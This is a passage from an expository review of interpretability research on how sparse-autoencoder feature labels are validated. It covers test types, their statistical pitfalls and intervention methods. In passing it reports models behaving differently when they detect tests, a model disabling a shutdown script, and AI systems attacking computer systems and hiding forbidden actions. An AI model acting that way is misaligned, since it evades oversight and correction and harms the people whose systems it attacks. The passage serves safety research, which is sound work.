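A network could have a feature that works like the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times, with a precise role in some internal procedure. No particular kind of text would activate it and no output token would reveal its role, so researchers could label it only after they had worked out the whole procedure. Realists would be right that the feature exists, but a label based on the texts that activate it most would be useless.

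A network may also do something without any feature that stands for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against the assumption that a system must contain an explicit representation of whatever it knows or wants. AlphaZero, a chess program, may choose a move because a search 200 moves deep found better positions after it. It stores the move but may have no variable that stores the reason. A bacterium behaves roughly as if it were trying to leave many descendants, but it has no representation of that goal. If deception in a language model similarly came from many small dispositions, people could read a complete list of the model's features, find none labelled "deception", and be wrongly reassured.

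Dennett's argument also has a more general form. Suppose a network recognises Arabic using an Arabic feature. Something has to compute that feature's activation. If that were always another labelled feature, the explanation would never end, so there must be some computation that no label describes. The label "Arabic" also leaves out how the recognition works. A feature that checks for Arabic letters and one that responds to Arabic grammar could both have this label.

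It is also unclear what counts as one concept. "Dog" could be one concept or a hundred breeds, and a larger dictionary can always divide it further. In the limit, an SAE with one entry for every text it was trained on would give perfect reconstructions but reveal nothing about the network.

A toy network shows how several descriptions can fit equally well. It classifies each of twenty pictures as containing a red cube, a red egg, a blue cube or a blue egg. Suppose one layer consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for cubes and −1 for eggs, so a red cube is (1, 1) and a blue egg is (−1, −1).

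Four property features can reproduce this layer exactly: red (1, 0), blue (−1, 0), cube (0, 1) and egg (0, −1). Two are active on every picture, each with activation 1. Four object features, such as "red cube" with direction (0.71, 0.71), can also reproduce the layer exactly, with only one active on each picture, at activation 1.41. An engineer who had built the network by hand to track colour and shape would call the property features the real ones. But an SAE's loss includes the sum of the activations, which is 2 for the properties and 1.41 for the objects, so training would favour the object features. If the layer had further numbers for small differences such as fur, a dictionary with one entry per picture could reproduce those too, again with one active entry at a time.

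Each description is useful. Someone who wants to test the network could use the object features to divide the pictures into four cases and check each case. There are only twenty possible inputs, so checking the network on every picture verifies it completely. But the descriptions suggest different things about new pictures. Someone who thinks in terms of properties will expect the second number to be 1 for a green cube, while the object features give no particular reason to expect that.

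Nobody writes a trained network's variables by hand, and they are hard to find even in very small networks. Researchers studied a network that had learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic, and concluded that one of its layers multiplied sines and cosines, but they could not explain how. A later hypothesis was that the layer did this by subtracting approximate squares. A further analysis found that it was approximating an integral whose value is the right answer.

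### Labels judged by what people can do with them

Two of the best-known interpretability teams no longer aim mainly for a complete description of the network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind now measures progress by proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for goals people cannot test directly, such as making future AI systems safe.

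The team's experience with SAEs is a large part of the argument. They worked on SAEs for much of 2024 and measured progress by how accurately a sparse dictionary could reproduce activations. The error shrank, but it was unclear what that meant for anyone who wanted to use the dictionary. They learned much more from proxy tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. SAEs were good at uncovering things nobody had been looking for, such as features that track whether the model has facts about a person or place.

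For a pragmatist, a label such as "evaluation awareness" is good if it helps people do something. Nanda and colleagues give an example from Anthropic, whose tests found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but the model had also become much better at detecting tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They could act on that result without deciding whether the direction was the network's own variable for being tested. But the label still had to be roughly right, because if subtracting the direction had merely made the model careless, the 8% would be poor evidence about its behaviour outside tests.

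Pragmatists can test understanding too. Nanda and colleagues suggest deriving a falsifiable prediction from an interpretation and checking it, which is very close to testing a link. They also warn against optimising too hard for a proxy. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception completely.

Sometimes researchers can usefully explain a model's behaviour without feature labels. The same team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused because it could not both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

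Joshi and colleagues connect the practical reading with the philosophers William James and John Dewey, who held that two theories with the same practical consequences do not really differ. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task matters beyond that task only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail the real goal. This is a good objection when people rely on a label in new conditions, but it has less force when they use a label once, for a task they can check directly.

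Anthropic announced a similar change in December 2026. Its interpretability team used to focus on decomposing models fully into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of model cognition at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading the models' output. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to find out why.

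According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. This makes the practical reading harder to separate from the realist one. An investigator who asks whether a model knew its target was real wants a true answer, so a label that is only convenient isn't enough.

### Concepts that have no human word

Realists and pragmatists mostly assume that ordinary words are enough to describe a network's concepts. Joshi and colleagues consider the possibility that some of these concepts would require new words. They cite John Hewitt and colleagues' 2025 work on "neologism learning" and a 2023 study by Lisa Schut and colleagues of concepts found in AlphaZero. Those concepts helped chess grandmasters improve, which suggests that some were new even to experts.

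Joshi and colleagues compare interpreting a network to a first meeting with speakers of an unknown language. A word that seems to mean "cold" could refer to temperature, discomfort or something metaphorical. An interpreter who knows only the English word will probably not notice the difference. A label such as "deception" could be a similarly rough translation.

Most neurons in Cammarata's audits got readable descriptions, but a readable description can still fit loosely, because people choose the nearest phrase they have. A more informative test would compare a label with close alternatives on texts where their predictions differ.

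Partial interpretation easily accommodates new words, because Carnap's rules were meant to introduce terms with no earlier meaning. Researchers could call a feature "blick" and publish its links. Readers could not give the word more meaning than the links support, as they are likely to do with "deception". But they would find "blick" much harder to reason with, which defeats much of the purpose of a label.

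### What correlations and interventions support

"This feature controls refusal" is a causal claim. Joshi and colleagues sort such claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, where each rung requires stronger evidence than the one below. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. In the table, x is a prompt, h is the network's internal representation at some layer, and y records whether the model refuses. The notation do(h := h̃) means a researcher sets h to a chosen value h̃.

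| Rung | Question about refusal | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does h predict refusal? p(y \| h) ≠ p(y) | Researchers can decode refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does setting h change how often the model refuses? p(y \| do(h := h̃)) | Changing h changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) |
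| Counterfactual | On one prompt x₀ where the model complied, would h̃ have led it to refuse? | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Correlations rank lowest because something else may explain them. For example, an earlier layer could detect violent language and affect both h and the refusal, without h affecting the refusal. Joshi and colleagues give a real example from BERT, an older language model. A simple classifier can read parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, but that accuracy alone cannot show that BERT uses parts of speech. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021), whom Joshi and colleagues cite, found that how accurately such classifiers can read a property does not correlate with how much the model's predictions depend on it.

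Even if changing h in an intervention is enough to make the model refuse, h might not be necessary, because another part of the network may be able to produce refusals too. The direction researchers add may also mix several concepts, or affect the model through a route the network does not normally use.

A label that a language model writes from a feature's top examples at first supports only a claim about correlation, because the evidence for it is that it predicts when the feature is active. People often use stronger words. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence. They based this on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure is not a count of false claims.

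### Equivalence classes and the two iron filings

Evidence from the right rung can still fit several hypotheses. Hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart form an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues call the quantity a researcher wants to know the estimand. It is identifiable if it has the same value for every hypothesis in a class and different values for different classes. The researcher can then estimate it to learn which class is right, but not which hypothesis within that class.

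If every plural subject in the test sentences ends in "s", for example, then "plural" and "ends in 's'" are in the same class. Both hypotheses predict the same response to "dogs" but different responses to "children", so the test sentences cannot show whether the feature responds to "children", however many there are.

Joshi and colleagues explain this with two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. People can look at, weigh and handle them without finding any difference, but a magnet separates them. Likewise, what people can discover about a network depends on how they can interact with it. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data will separate a feature for sentiment from a feature for topic.

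The usual training objectives do not solve this problem. If an autoencoder reconstructs activations well, one can mix its features together, undo the mixing in the decoder, and get exactly the same reconstruction. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these mixtures, but different sparse dictionaries can still do about equally well. Some researchers try to narrow the range of possible solutions with better data. Sparse shift autoencoders, for instance, learn from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If the differences are varied enough and certain assumptions hold, the method recovers the concepts up to their order and scale.

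The task determines how small the class needs to be. Researchers can divide activations into two groups if they know the activations only up to a linear remixing and a shift. Steering may require only the subspace that a group of related concepts shares. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating the individual element.

### Rerunning a network on the same prompt

Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This is surprising, because networks are much easier to study than people. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot go back and withhold a drug from the same patient.

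Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps: inferring the hidden background factors from what actually happened, changing the variable in question, and working out the result with the background factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues apply it to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have produced if layer 5's activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". In their view, the standard method of copying activations from one run into another performs the second step but lacks the structural model required for the other two.

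A network with known weights seems to be such a model. The prompt and the weights determine every activation, so no hidden factors are left to infer. A researcher can copy the Colosseum activations into layer 5 and compute everything after it. If the result is "Rome", the network would have produced "Rome" in that run with those activations.

When a model samples its output, the result depends partly on chance. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful prompt with probability 0.6. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the model refuses if the number is below 0.6. This time the number was 0.7, so the model complied. Raising one feature would have increased the probability of refusal to 0.8. Would the model then have refused?

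- If the software recorded the number, the answer is yes, because 0.7 is below 0.8.
- If it did not, the researcher knows only that the number was between 0.6 and 1. Half of that range is below 0.8, so the chance is 50%.
- In new runs with fresh random numbers, the model would refuse 80% of the time.

Only the last answer is interventional. The other two are about the run that actually took place, and researchers can get them by keeping good records. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when copying activations amounts to a counterfactual. For questions about activations, the answer appears to be that it does whenever the researcher has the weights and the random numbers and can repeat the computation exactly. (Rounding can differ slightly between runs on some hardware.)

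Their scepticism is better founded when the question contains a label. Suppose a feature labelled "harmful request" has an activation of 5, and someone asks whether the model would have complied if it had not recognised the request as harmful. The researcher could rerun the model with the feature set to 0, to its average on harmless prompts, or to its value on a harmless version of the same prompt. Each choice gives an exact answer, but the answers may differ. If 3 of the 5 units came from the harmful content and 2 from the fact that the request was an order, setting the feature to 0 removes both. The weights do not determine which change counts as "not recognising the request as harmful". People have to use the label to decide that, so the rerun cannot by itself show that the label is right.

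A rerun also doesn't show what would happen on other prompts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that pinning down a feature's meaning precisely requires counterfactual evidence. But even if researchers reran those test sentences with every possible activation, "plural" and "ends in 's'" would fit the results equally well until they tried a new sentence, such as one containing "children", which is plural but doesn't end in "s".

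### Four responses to the same failed test

The practical differences between these readings are clearest when a label fails, for example if a feature labelled "plural nouns" passes every test in English but stays inactive on the Spanish "los perros".

A realist would conclude that the label was always wrong, since the feature stands for something narrower. On the partial view, the label was right within its tested range and had no settled meaning for Spanish. Researchers can now restrict the label to English or look for a better feature. Both sides agree that results in English could not show how the feature behaves in Spanish. Realists also expect different methods to keep finding the same features, because they take features to be the network's own units. Researchers can check this by comparing dictionaries trained from different random seeds.

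If the label "plural" fails on Spanish text, a pragmatist might not mind unless somebody wanted to use it there. Partial interpretation also avoids claims about a hidden essence, but under it the failure still counts against an unrestricted label, whether or not anyone cares about Spanish. A label can then be useful and false, as "evaluation awareness" would be if the direction with that label really controlled how careful the model is. Those who doubt that human words fit features could take the failure as a sign that the feature follows some category other than "plural", and partial interpretation would let them give that category a new name.

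The causal reading is the closest to partial interpretation. Joshi and colleagues would say that the English tests never identified how the feature behaves in Spanish. They also say that identifiability concerns the structure people can recover, not which entities exist. The two views differ mainly over input links. For Joshi and colleagues, a match between a label and a feature's activations is evidence from the lowest rung of the causal ladder and does not yet establish the feature's causal role. On the partial view, an input link already gives the label some of its meaning. A feature that was active on every plural noun but never affected a verb could keep the label "plural nouns", as long as people used the label only to say when the feature is active.

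## Observational tests of whether a label predicts when its feature is active

If part of a label's meaning comes from its feature's activations, someone who knows only the label should be able to predict those activations on new texts. Researchers test this by giving the label to a judge, usually a language model, and comparing the judge's predictions with the real activations. A label can score very well on these tests and still be a poor guide to when its feature is active.

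### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the oldest of the tests and comes from OpenAI's 2023 project on neurons. The judge reads the label and a text, then predicts the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, calculates over all tokens in all test texts together:

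$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar{a})(\hat{a}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (\hat{a}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here a is the true activation at a token, â is the predicted one, and the bars stand for averages. Suppose a feature's activations on the five words of "The dogs chased two cats" are 0, 3, 0, 0 and 2. A judge with the label "plural nouns" might predict 0, 8, 0, 0 and 8. The correlation r is 0.97 even though the predictions are far too high, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change r.

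Pooling the tokens lets a judge get a moderate score by knowing which texts activate a neuron, even if it doesn't know which tokens do, because OpenAI's test texts for each neuron mix those that activate it most with random ones. Chen checked this on 400 neurons from OpenAI's release. Predicting each text's true average activation at every token would score 0.288 on average, while GPT-4's actual predictions scored 0.160. Even a judge that scored much higher than GPT-4 might therefore be unable to locate the right tokens.

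Simulation is also expensive, since the judge has to produce a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced cheaper tests, including detection and fuzzing. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its software and an open model would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

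In a detection test, the tester collects some texts that activate the feature and some that don't. The judge sees the label and one text at a time, and answers whether anything in the text fits the label. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active texts that got a "yes" and the share of inactive texts that got a "no", so guessing gives 50%.

Fuzzing is like detection, except that the tester marks some tokens in each text and the judge answers whether the marked tokens fit the label. In an active text, the marks go on the tokens where the feature is active, so fuzzing checks the feature's location, unlike detection. A feature that is active on the verb after a plural noun could pass detection with the label "plural nouns", because every text that activates it contains one, but it would fail fuzzing because the marks would be on verbs. The judge doesn't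 rate how strongly the feature is active in either test, so an activation of 0.3 counts as much as one of 3.2.

### How a good score can hide a poor input link

Suppose that out of 10,000 texts, a feature is active on 100 and its label is true of 400, with 80 texts in both groups.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label true | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Label false | 20 | 9,580 | 9,600 |
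| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A judge who applies the label perfectly will answer "yes" on 80 of the 100 active texts (80%) and "no" on 9,580 of the 9,900 inactive texts (96.8%), so the balanced accuracy is about 88%. But the label is true of 400 texts, and the feature is active on only 80 of them, so anyone who uses the label to predict that the feature is active will be wrong on four out of five of those texts.

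The two results differ because the 320 exceptions are a small share of the 9,900 inactive texts but a large share of the 400 texts that fit the label. The gap between them grows as the feature becomes rarer. If the feature were active on only 10 texts and both of the judge's rates stayed the same, the balanced accuracy would still be 88%, but the feature would be active on only about 2% of the texts that fit the label.

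Testers don't usually judge all 10,000 texts, and a small random sample is unreliable because 100 random texts would have a 37% chance of containing no active text. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set would probably contain neither, so it could not test the label. Testers therefore usually pick the active texts deliberately, using, for example, 50 active and 50 inactive texts. In our example, the inactive half would then contain fewer than two exceptions on average, and about a fifth of such test sets would contain none. Roughly 96% of the judge's "yes" answers would be correct, compared with 20% on the full collection.

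A tester can reveal the exceptions by choosing harder inactive texts. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, pick inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones, because they found that automatic labels tend to be too broad. If half of the inactive test texts in our example came from the 320 exceptions, and the other half from texts that don't fit the label, the judge would wrongly accept the exceptions. Balanced accuracy would drop from 88% to 65%, even though the feature and label are the same.

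Published labels can be much worse than the one in this example. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs" that seems to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label correctly describes "Hates", but texts that a language model wrote to fit the label did not activate the feature. The same happened with a feature labelled as responding to web development instructions, which turned out to respond to the programming language Dart.

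### Test items that reveal the answer

A judge's score is evidence for a label only if the judge needed the label to get it. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing tests of 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels. The site cuts each active text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so in 91% of active texts the strongest token is the ninth. Testers almost always mark the ninth token in active texts and almost never in inactive ones. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark, without reading the label or the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 98%. The language-model judges that had read both reached 84%. (Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. A rule that only counts the marks, and depends less on the reconstruction, scored 97%.)

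The judges may not have used this clue. They mostly answered correctly when the ninth token's mark pointed to the wrong answer, though each judge saw only 16 such texts. Chen also ran simulation with a different judge on texts cut at random positions, where the clue is absent. The average correlation was 0.33 with the correct labels and 0.01 after Chen shuffled the labels among the features, which is good evidence that labels carry information about activations. The same judge averaged 0.48 on Neuronpedia's texts. Those texts also differ in length and selection, so the clue may not explain the whole gap, but a score of 0.48 is hard to interpret without knowing how the tester built the items.

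A feature's score can also change a lot when researchers repeat the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For simulation, this share was 0.86 on one model and 0.93 on another when they only reworded the labels, but about zero on both when they drew a new random set of activating texts. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten highest in the next, although the average score over all features barely changed. The choice of text collection also affected scores, and these choices together had a larger effect than the type of SAE.

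Chen's simulation scores were much steadier, with a reliability of roughly 0.9 between two halves of each feature's texts, so not every procedure has this problem. But most people who look up a feature see a single score for a single label, and that score could easily be due to which texts happened to be sampled.

Averages over a whole dictionary can also mislead because they count every feature equally, while a few features account for much of the activity. Zhang and Wang report that in dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 entries, the ten most frequently active features typically supply about 8% of the total activation on an input. They found that the features contributing most were systematically harder to interpret than the rest, so an average overstates how well labels describe what is active on a typical text.

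### Feature sensitivity

A detection score does not include feature sensitivity, the share of texts with the labelled property on which the feature is active. Sensitivity is 20% in the example above. It could be low because the label is too broad, as with "Hates". The label could also be right about what the feature generally responds to, while the feature is inactive in many relevant cases for no obvious reason.

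Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, checked for the second problem without using the label. They gave 15 short texts that activate a feature, with the activating tokens highlighted, to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten new texts that shared whatever the examples had in common. They then ran the new texts through the network and counted how many activated the feature. In early trials they also put an automatic label in the prompt, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

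The method works only if the new texts resemble the old ones. To check this, annotators, including at least one of the authors, compared 102 texts with activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the failed texts "unrelated". The test was small, but it makes it unlikely that most of the failures came from badly written texts.

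In a dictionary of about a million entries for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features studied scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of labels. Of these, 82 (about 6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. Some of these failures may come from the test itself, since a feature was more likely to stay inactive when the relevant word came very early in the text.

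A feature can do well on this test and still have a bad label. For example, feature 108 in Pythia-70m activates most strongly on words for people. A language model shown its top examples would write more texts about groups of people, and the feature would probably activate on them. But if the feature stays inactive on "lamps" and "trucks", the label "plural nouns" still has a poor input link. Tian and colleagues measure how consistent a feature is, as if it had a perfect label. Most of the features they tested were consistent, so when a real label has low sensitivity, the label is more likely to be the cause than the feature.

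Wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million entries, compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000. Smaller dictionaries of seven different types showed the same trend. One known cause is that a general feature, such as one for mathematics, can stay inactive when a more specific one for algebra is active, and wider dictionaries have more of these specific features.

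The comparison leaves out many features, though. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if it had at least 15 activations in 2 million tokens and nearly all of its shortened examples still activated it. The second condition alone removed 51% of features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. The trend held when they changed this cutoff or adjusted for how often features were active, but rare features and those that depend on long passages remain largely untested.

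Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied rare features directly and found a different cause. They tested whether features in TopK dictionaries stayed active when a text was paraphrased. As k, the number of features kept for each input, rose from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.65 to 0.50. Quadrupling the dictionary's width had almost no effect. Rare features are often only just among the top k, so a small change in wording can push them out.

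This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that at a fixed width, dictionaries with more active features had higher sensitivity. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. The large dictionaries in the earlier study give each feature its own threshold, so one feature being active doesn't prevent another from being active, and the widest TopK dictionary in the later study had only 12,288 entries. Either way, someone who wants to know how often a feature labelled "harmful request" is active on harmful requests should measure its sensitivity in the dictionary they are using.

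### One label for many features

The tests so far check whether a single feature's label fits. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counts how many features share a label. Human experts had labelled the 722 features, from Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B, for an earlier project, Sparse Feature Circuits. They used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features share theirs with at least one other. The most common label is "plural nouns", which 101 features have.

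McCann measures the loss in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify something. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. The average over all features is

$$\sum_{\text{labels}} \frac{n}{722}\,\log_2 n \approx 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

The labels therefore supply 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits amount to choosing among about seven features. The label "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 101/722 × log₂ 101 ≈ 0.93 of those remaining bits, or about a third.

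These figures probably don't apply to dictionaries in general. The 15 most common labels cover 326 of the 722 features, and all 15 are about grammatical number or gender, such as "promotes singular verbs", "plural animate nouns" and "she". A random sample from a general dictionary would be very unlikely to contain 45% grammar features. The original project traced how models perform particular tasks, and the labels are strong evidence that many of those tasks involved matching verbs or pronouns to nouns. Researchers who select features for their part in such tasks will find many that deserve the same label. McCann partly acknowledges this, attributing the higher rate of label sharing in Gemma to the number of its features from "the same conceptual region".

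McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap even more, but did not measure this. The count also depends on exact wording. "Plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels, though they mean nearly the same thing, so 235 may overstate the number of different descriptions.

Features can reasonably share a label. Because each layer adds to the network's state, information that a noun is plural can remain readable for many layers. Researchers train a separate dictionary at each layer, and each may well contain a feature for that information. By McCann's count, the 101 features labelled "plural nouns" come from 18 layers. The label can be accurate for all of them, and it doesn't need to distinguish them because people can already do so by model, layer and number. McCann also accepts that some repetition of this kind may be harmless.

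Sharing a label is more of a problem when the features respond to different things. According to the experts' notes, one "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra, another in scientific writing, and another in several languages. Ten features labelled "she" come from a single layer and component, so passing information between layers cannot explain why there are so many. They could be near duplicates or respond to "she" in different contexts. Someone who reads that a model "uses the 'she' feature" could not tell which of the ten is meant.

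McCann proves that two features with the same label get the same detection score if they are active on the same test texts. This is correct but not very damaging, because the label then fits both equally well on those texts. The more useful contribution is a proposed test, the discrimination score, which has four steps:

1. Find the features that are most similar to the one being tested, measured by how much the sets of texts that activate them overlap.
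2. For each similar feature, pick a text that activates only the tested feature and a text that activates only the similar one.
3. Give the judge the label of the tested feature and ask how likely each text is to activate it.
4. Count how often the judge gives the higher probability to the correct text.

Suppose one feature is active on plural words for people and another on plural words for objects. The two texts might be "The children left" and "The lamps broke". With the label "plural nouns", the judge can only guess, so the score will be about 0.5. It would be 0 if the judge gave both texts the same probability every time, because McCann's formula counts a tie as a failure. With the label "plural nouns for people", the score should be close to 1. McCann has not run the test and estimates that it would take about 32 times as many judgements as detection.

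The discrimination score rightly does not penalise a label when two features are active on exactly the same texts, because no suitable pair of texts exists. But if the features differ only by random noise, the pairs will consist of noise, and an accurate label will get a poor score. McCann's alternative, which divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share it, takes less compute but is much cruder. It would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01, and adding a different number to the end of each label would restore the original score.

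Discrimination also cannot replace sensitivity, because it uses only texts that activate at least one of the two features. A label could score perfectly even if hundreds of other texts fit it but activate neither feature.

### Scores without labels and features with several meanings

A label can score badly because the explainer wrote a bad label or because the feature doesn't respond to anything people can describe. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) separates these two causes by testing features without labels. In its main test, intruder detection, a person or language model sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and tries to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

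The researchers did this themselves for 105 features of a small language model and were right 64% of the time on average, or 78% when the four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results correlated with theirs at 0.83. For large dictionaries they suggest a faster version, which uses a small model to turn each text into a list of numbers and checks whether activating texts are closer to each other than to the rest. This version's results correlated with the human results about as well (0.78), but only after they had trained the small model for the task.

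Among tests that use labels, fuzzing correlated with the human results at 0.77 and detection at only 0.48. Van der Ben and colleagues, however, found that detection was the steadiest test and that fuzzing was unreliable under every change they made. Both findings could be right, because a test's scores can vary with the texts or wording used and still be right on average. Paulo and Belrose used 100 prompts per feature for each automated test, which would average out some of the noise. Neither study supports relying on a single fuzzing score.

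Intruder detection tests whether a feature's activating texts have something recognisable in common. The intruder is a text that activates other features, so it will usually be about something else. A feature that responds only to "Hates" in film titles would be very easy to recognise, but the test would not show how narrow it is.

Paulo and Belrose also changed the test so that all five texts activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. If a feature detected one thing, strong and weak examples should look alike. A language model picked out one weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Weak activations often look different from strong ones, which is a problem for any label based only on the top examples.

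Some researchers respond by giving a feature several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples texts from several levels of high activation, groups them by meaning, and labels each group separately. The neuron in Bricken and colleagues' study that is active on citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean text could then have four accurate labels instead of one vague one. But researchers have to choose the number of groups beforehand, and the method produces that many even if the feature responds to a single thing. Extra descriptions also make it easier to cover all the activations, since "citations or dialogue or Korean text" fits far more texts than any one of its parts. It makes sense to treat each description as its own input link and measure its sensitivity separately.

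### Counterexamples

Researchers can test a label more aggressively by searching for texts that contradict it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this with "reasoning" features in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, later published as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. Other researchers had found such features by comparing texts in which a model reasons step by step with ordinary texts, and picking the features whose activations differed most. But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, since models often write "wait" or "let" when they reason. The paper uses a simplified mathematical model to explain why an SAE might favour the vocabulary: a recurring word needs only one direction, while reasoning varies over many directions, each weak enough for the sparsity penalty to suppress.

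The researchers took the 100 most promising features for each combination of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. This raised the activations of 45–90% of the features, including those with small effects. In the main experiments, the effect was large for 23–66% of features. Adding "wait" to a sentence doesn't turn it into reasoning, so a feature that responds strongly to that change is at best partly about reasoning.

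They then chose 248 features that had passed this test and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to each label. In up to ten rounds, it wrote non-reasoning texts to try to activate the feature and reworded reasoning texts to try to keep it inactive. One feature was active on a complaint about a coffee machine that began "Okay, the biggest issue" but inactive on a proof about rational numbers. None of the 248 met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

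The meaning of this result depends on how strictly one reads the label. If "reasoning" means that the feature is active on all reasoning and nothing else, a single counterexample refutes it. But input links can have exceptions, as Carnap's probabilistic rules do, and then the rate of exceptions matters. The search could stop once it had three texts of each kind. In the example with 400 texts that fit the label, a feature with 20% sensitivity stays inactive on 320 of them, and one with 95% sensitivity stays inactive on 20, so a good search could find three in either case. Running the same search on labels known to be accurate would help, because a method that finds counterexamples to every label would reveal little about reasoning in particular.

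The word-insertion test is easier to interpret because it compares average activations with and without the added words. Its large effects are strong evidence against many individual labels, but they don't show that the models lack internal representations of reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues note that these representations could be spread over many features, or mixed with vocabulary in a single feature.

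### Features that are active but have no effect

Researchers can write new texts to distinguish between labels that ordinary texts cannot separate, such as "plural" and "ends in 's'". Inserting words into a text also supports the causal claim that those words made the feature active. But all of these tests measure only the feature's activation, not what happens afterwards.

If a neuron had perfect scores for "plural nouns" on every test in this section, setting to zero all the weights through which it affects the rest of the network would not change those scores, because its activation on any text depends only on what comes before it in the network. The model would no longer use the neuron for anything, so its choice between "is" and "are" could not depend on it. High scores don't even require a trained dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines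 do about as well as trained SAEs. To find out whether the model uses a feature in the way its label suggests, researchers have to change the feature while the model runs.

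## Intervention tests of whether a feature changes behaviour as its label says

If a model uses a feature labelled "plural nouns" to choose verbs, removing the feature after "The dogs" should make "are" less likely. Researchers test predictions like this by editing the activation vector at one layer and letting the later layers compute the output as usual. Sometimes the feature affects the model's behaviour in a way that has little to do with the label.

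### Ablation, steering and interchange interventions

Three kinds of edit are common. In the formulas, **x** is the activation vector, a is the feature's activation and **d** is its direction in the dictionary. Ablation removes the feature's contribution:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - a\,\mathbf{d}$$

Steering adds some amount of the direction, or subtracts it if the strength s is negative. Researchers often measure the amount in multiples of m, the feature's highest activation on ordinary text:

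$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + s\,m\,\mathbf{d}$$

An interchange intervention copies the feature's activation from a run on one text, the source, into a run on another, the base:

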